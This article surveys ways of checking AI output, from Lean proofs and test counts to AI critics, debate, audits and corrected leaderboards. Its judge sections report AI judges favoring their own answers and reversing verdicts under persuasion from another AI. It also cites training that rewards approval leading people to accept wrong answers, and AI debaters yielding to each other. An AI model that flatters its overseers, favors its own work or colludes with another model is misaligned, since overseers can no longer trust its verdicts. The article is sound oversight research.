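The strictest check is a formal proof, in which someone writes both the theorem and its proof in a programming language such as Lean. A small program then accepts each step only if fixed rules of logic allow it. A formal proof must include even the steps that a prose proof would skip as obvious, so a gap can't hide behind a word like "clearly". Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a column on AI and mathematics, says the aim is to take expertise and persuasion out of the process.

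Writing formal proofs used to be slow. In 2013 the mathematician Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. The proof needed repairs, grew to more than 500 pages, and wasn't formalized until November 2026. By then AI had made the work much faster. In September, Anthropic announced that a swarm of agents had formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and by November the same job took 30 hours.

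On October 18, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 conjecture about how sharply waves can focus. A version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs, was ready the next day, according to 张's *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现* (2026). An overseer can therefore know that the argument is valid without understanding it, although OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes such manuscripts as "raw research data" that experts still have to turn into understanding. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had tried ten research-level problems with ordinary written proofs, and it conceded in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that their correctness was "hard to establish without expert review".

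Many AI proofs still have no formal version. On October 6, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts complete Lean proofs for 42% of them, while Quanta Magazine puts the share at about a third. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider such corrections normal for frontier mathematics.

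### What a proof checker leaves to people

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it can't check that the formal statement matches the announced result. Suppose someone tries to prove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but mistakenly defines "prime" as "odd". The theorem is then trivial, since any even number is 1 plus an odd number. Lean would accept the proof because every step is valid.

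A milder case is OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists, a result about the mathematical foundations of particle physics. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reviewed it as a committee of physicists in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*. They write that a computer settles whether the proof is valid, and that the hard question is whether the theorem is the one announced. The formal theorem OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. It also found that OpenAI had not properly credited earlier work, which no proof checker would detect.

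How much people have to read depends on the statement and its definitions, not on the length of the proof. The formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem is about 13 million lines long, but the theorem is only that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Many people could check that a short formal statement means this, but few could check a formal definition of a quantum field theory. The rest have to trust someone's explanation of it, so persuasion can again affect what they accept. Leech and colleagues report that, as of October 10, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements of OpenAI's results matched the original problems.

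People also have to check which claims the formal proof covers. In December 2026, OpenAI published six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Lean accepted a proof that one counterexample exists, which is enough to refute the conjecture. The papers also make broader claims, for example that there are infinitely many counterexamples (GeekRadar, *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?*, 2026). A reader who hears only that "the proof passed Lean" could easily trust all the claims equally.

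### How many tests are enough?

Tests are a weaker guarantee than proofs, because a program can be right on every input in the tests and wrong on others. If it fails on a share q of all inputs, and a tester picks n inputs at random, then

chance that every test passes = (1 − q)ⁿ

If the 34 tests that Wen and colleagues ran on an average program had been random, a program that fails on 5% of inputs would have passed them all 17% of the time, and one that fails on 1% would have passed them all 71% of the time. For a 95% chance of exposing a fault, the number of random tests a tester needs is about 3 divided by the failure rate, which is 60 for the first program and 300 for the second. If a program fails only on February 29, the tester needs more than 4,000 random dates, so good testers choose unusual cases on purpose.

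The choice of tests can change results considerably. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, gave a popular coding benchmark about 80 times as many tests, and the share of programs that passed fell by up to 29%.

Models now often write the tests as well as the program, so an overseer who skims a long list of passing tests is still judging by appearance. One remedy is to plant known bugs in the program and count how many the tests catch. If they catch only 8 out of 20, passing them is weak evidence that the original program is correct.

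### Time, expertise and sources

Most outputs have no formal proof or test, so someone has to read them. More time helps a lot when the answer is in the material. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2022), who created the QuALITY questions that Wen and colleagues later used, found that people under tight time limits could answer only about half of them. Without those limits, people were right 93.5% of the time.

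Expertise helps because an expert can recognize mistakes that a layperson would miss even after repeated rereading. But experts also work in a hurry, and a well-organized answer gives them little reason to slow down. The expert jury in the Polish legal study found invented statutes only on a closer reading.

Looking up sources depends less on the reader's impression, because a cited study either contains the figure or doesn't, however naturally the figure fits into the argument. An overseer can also check just a sample of the claims. In the most persuasive of the political conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied, 30% of the claims were inaccurate. At that rate, checking three randomly chosen claims would find at least one inaccurate claim about two-thirds of the time (1 − 0.7³ = 0.66), and checking five would do so 83% of the time. The choice has to be random because people tend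 to check claims that look odd, and fluent errors don't look odd. Even checking every claim can miss a misleading selection of true ones.

### When an AI points out the flaws

An AI model can direct a reviewer's attention to likely mistakes. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained models at OpenAI to critique code. To know where the errors were, they had contractors insert subtle bugs into programs ChatGPT had written and describe each one. They also collected programs with mistakes ChatGPT had made on its own.

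The AI critics caught more bugs than contractors OpenAI paid to review code. On naturally occurring mistakes, evaluators preferred the AI's critique to a human one in 63% of cases. The bug counts are better evidence than this preference, because evaluators can prefer a critique that is fluent but wrong. The critics also reported bugs that didn't exist, which could lead a reviewer to reject sound code. Reviewers working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

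Whether such help is worthwhile depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Suppose that 20 of 100 programs are faulty. Here is what an invented reviewer might do:

| | Alone | With AI critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty programs rejected | 10 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Sound programs rejected | 4 of 80 | 16 of 80 |
| Wrong verdicts | 14 | 20 |
| Share of approved programs that are faulty | 12% | 6% |

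The critiques halve the share of approved programs that are faulty, but the reviewer is wrong more often. The extra errors are worth accepting for hospital software but probably not for a prototype.

### Hearing both sides

Debate gives the job of finding flaws to an opponent. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested it on QuALITY questions about stories. Two strong models had access to the relevant story and argued for different answers, one of which was right. The judge, either a person or a weaker model, read the arguments but not the story. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked the genuine quotations.

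People who judged these debates chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. Weaker models acting as judges chose it 76% of the time, compared with 48%. Judges also became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive. Wen and colleagues found the opposite on questions from the same dataset, where training a single model to win approval led people to accept more wrong answers. A likely reason for the difference is that a persuasive debater is also better at exposing the other side's mistakes. The marked quotations, which polish can't influence, probably helped as well.

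Hearing from one expert is less reliable than hearing from two who disagree. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues used people as the experts. Judges who heard two opposing experts were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% for judges who heard a single expert, who was assigned to the wrong answer half of the time.

Most of these gains come from tasks where the debaters can see something the judge can't. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) also tried debate on problems where the judge had the same information, such as mathematics and coding, and the results were mixed compared with letting the judge answer alone. Debate also fails if the debaters stop disagreeing. *Jagged Judges* (2026) cites 2025 work by Yao and colleagues in which AI debaters gave in to each other and produced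 worse results than a single model. The QuALITY experiments also always included the right answer among the options, whereas a real overseer may be hearing a debate between two wrong answers.

### Do AI judges favor their own answers?

AI judges have their own preferences. Panickssery and colleagues (2024) reported that models that were better at recognizing their own news summaries also favored them more. This preference may extend to AI writing in general. In *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025), models choosing between items described by people and items described by an AI picked the AI-described ones more often than human judges did.

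*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) questions how much of this is self-preference. Researchers usually measure how often a judge votes for its own answer when that answer is worse than its rival's. But the judge couldn't answer these questions well, so it may be guessing when it votes. The paper therefore replaces the judge's losing answer with another model's losing answer. If the judge votes for that answer just as often, there is no sign that it favors itself.

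They repeated four earlier studies this way, with 16 models on nine datasets. On average, the judges' uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and about half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant. These are the results for one family of models, Qwen 2.5, on open-ended requests:

| Size of the judge (parameters) | Average probability of voting for its own losing answer | Difference from another model's losing answer |
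|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5 billion | 48.7% | −0.4 |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | −2.3 |
| 7 billion | 37.6% | +4.9 |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | +9.2 |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | +11.9 |

In the middle column, larger judges look less biased, but the right-hand column suggests that the small judges were guessing and the larger ones did favor themselves. The remaining bias may be overstated because the researchers matched answers only on having lost. A large model's losing answers are probably better than most other losing answers, so a judge could have good reason to prefer them. The three other AI models that decided which answers had lost may also have been wrong.

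A judge that guesses is no more useful to an overseer than one that favors its own answers. On reading-comprehension questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers a 33.5% chance of beating the right one, and other models' wrong answers about a 41% chance. Using a judge from another company would remove any self-preference, but an equally weak judge would make about as many mistakes. An overseer needs a more capable judge or a gold label to catch those errors.

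### Judges that change their minds

A reliable judge should also keep its verdict unless it has a good reason to change it. *Jagged Judges*, from Meta, tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models judged, for example, whether a request was unsafe or whether an AI had written a text. The researchers then asked again, expressed doubt, or had another AI argue for the opposite verdict over ten turns.

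The judges changed 2% to 9% of their verdicts when the researchers only repeated the question or made trivial changes to it. A false claim that independent reviewers all disagreed changed 25% to 71% of yes-or-no verdicts, depending on the task, and the AI persuader changed 62% to 91%. By another measure in the same study, the judges still held about half of their original verdicts after ten turns with the persuader, perhaps because some of them changed back.

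These rates are higher than an overseer would normally see, because the study selected cases that judges found uncertain. It also turned off step-by-step reasoning for the OpenAI and Anthropic models. Still, comparing the kinds of pressure is useful. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent judge when asked again, yet it changed 44% of its verdicts under sustained pressure. An overseer who tests a judge only by repeating the question could greatly overestimate its reliability.

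The changes were mostly for the worse, but this doesn't mean that the judges found falsehoods more convincing. Pressure unrelated to the truth will lower the accuracy of any judge that is usually right. Suppose a judge is right on 80 of 100 items and an opponent gets it to change 30 verdicts at random. On average, 24 right verdicts become wrong and six wrong ones become right, so accuracy falls to 62%.

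Judging whether an AI had written a text was among the least stable tasks. Averaged over all kinds of pressure, GPT-5 kept only 10% of its yes-or-no verdicts, while Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 83%. A student who disputes a chatbot's verdict on an essay may therefore change it without offering any evidence. Disagreement between several models before anyone applied pressure was the best inexpensive warning sign, so an overseer could send the cases on which models disagree to a person.

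### Fluent language that is wrong

Some errors are grammatical. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested how well more than 50 models judge whether a sentence is grammatical. Linguists wrote the sentences in 30 languages, and whether each is correct depends on grammar English doesn't have, such as the Finnish rule about which vowels can appear in the same word. The best model reached a Matthews correlation of 0.36, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If half of the sentences are faulty and a model is as likely to accept a faulty sentence as to reject a correct one, that is 68% accuracy.

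The models erred mostly by accepting faulty sentences. Models that translated competently often did little better than chance. The linguists had deliberately kept the sentences that current models found hardest, so the scores don't apply to ordinary proofreading. Still, a model that writes good Finnish may not be a safe choice for checking a Finnish contract.

An overseer who can't read the language can also have a model translate an English text into it and back, then compare the two English versions, as Burkert and colleagues did to test translation. If "must not exceed 5 mg" comes back as "must exceed 5 mg", something went wrong, however smoothly both versions read. The comparison can't show which step caused the error, and the translation can be wrong even when the two English versions agree.

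### Correcting rankings for length and style

Chatbot rankings often come from judges who pick the better of two answers, and longer answers tend to win. Statisticians can estimate how much length contributes and subtract it. In a simple version,

log-odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + c × (length of A − length of B)

Fitting this formula to many comparisons gives the value of c. The ranking then uses only the strengths, as if all answers were equally long. Suppose a model wins 60% of its comparisons, a log-odds of 0.41, and its longer answers account for 0.30 of this. The remaining 0.11 corresponds to winning 53%.

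*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, by Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), applies a related formula to an AI judge's choices to correct for length. Telling one model to be brief or wordy moved its win rate between 23% and 64% before the correction, and between 42% and 52% after it. In *Does Style Matter?* (2024), Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang extended the approach to headings, bold type and lists in votes from Chatbot Arena. Length had the largest effect, and several models changed rank once the formula accounted for style.

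Such a correction removes only the effects of what it measures. It can't remove the effect of an assertive tone or an invented statistic unless someone finds a way to count them. It may also remove too much, since some answers are longer because they cover something the shorter ones left out. The corrected ranking still reflects the judges' other mistakes, such as preferring a wrong answer to a right one of the same length and layout.

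### When the answer key is wrong

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished research calculations from theoretical physicists, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. The answers were converted to hard-to-guess numbers, which allowed grading without a judge who might be swayed by the explanation. Like every check against a gold label, this one assumes that the label is right.

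GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 right. Its score was lower at first because several of its answers didn't match the solutions written by specialists, who had in many cases adapted calculations from their own papers. When the researchers went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in those solutions, and each corrected solution matched the model's answer.

Errors in an answer key matter more as models improve. Suppose a key is wrong on 40 of 1,000 questions. A model that is right 80% of the time will disagree with the key about 232 times and be right in only 32 of those cases. A model that is right 98% of the time will disagree about 59 times and be right in 39 of them, so about two-thirds of its apparent mistakes are mistakes in the key.

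This may have distorted published estimates of what models can do in physics. *Is Physics Dead?* (Sous, 2026) notes that GPT-5.6 Sol officially scored 32% on one research-level benchmark and 47% on the physics part of another. Sous and colleagues had Yale physicists re-grade several such tests. They concluded that the evaluations were broken and that the leading models scored close to the maximum on leading benchmarks.

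When a strong model disagrees with the key, an overseer shouldn't change the key just because the model's explanation is persuasive. Chandra and colleagues had the experts redo the work. Rechecking only the disagreements still makes the final score slightly too favorable, since nobody re-examines the questions on which the model and the key share a mistake. Rechecking a few of the agreements as well would show how common these shared mistakes are. Published mathematics contains errors too. Quanta Magazine reports that the startup Axiom Math found 96 errors in 47 papers, all minor and correctable, while formalizing the classification of finite simple groups, a proof that spans tens of thousands of pages.

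### Auditing a random sample

Careful checks are usually too expensive to run on every output, but an overseer can run them on a random sample. Suppose that an institution has approved thousands of answers. It picks 200 of them at random, has experts check each one against its sources without a time limit, and finds that 30 are wrong. The estimated error rate is 30/200 = 15%, and the usual margin of error is

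1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / 200) = 0.049

or about 5 percentage points either way. The margin hardly depends on whether the institution approved 5,000 answers or 5 million. It also doesn't depend on how the answers are written, because a random draw picks a polished answer as readily as a clumsy one. Complaints from users are a much worse guide, since people complain about the errors they notice.

Auditors can still mistake wrong answers for right ones. If they find an error rate of 15% but catch only 75% of the wrong answers and never reject a right one, the true rate is 20%. If they also reject 3% of the right answers, the same correction used for a detector's flags gives a true rate of (0.15 − 0.03) / (0.75 − 0.03), or about 17%. The institution can measure how often auditors catch wrong answers and reject right ones by slipping some well-written answers that it knows to be right or wrong into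 the sample.

A developer could find out whether training had made wrong answers more likely to win approval by independently checking samples of approved answers before and after it, but 200 answers each time may be too few. Suppose the error rate among approved answers was 10% before a model's latest round of training and 15% after it. With 200 answers checked each time, the margin on the difference is about 6.5 points, so the 5-point increase could be due to chance. Checking 800 answers each time would reduce the margin to 3.2 points and make the increase clear.

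Rare errors are even harder to find. If auditors find no dangerous answers in a sample of 200, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%. An institution that gives medical advice should therefore check extra answers where a mistake could do the most harm, such as those that recommend a dose.
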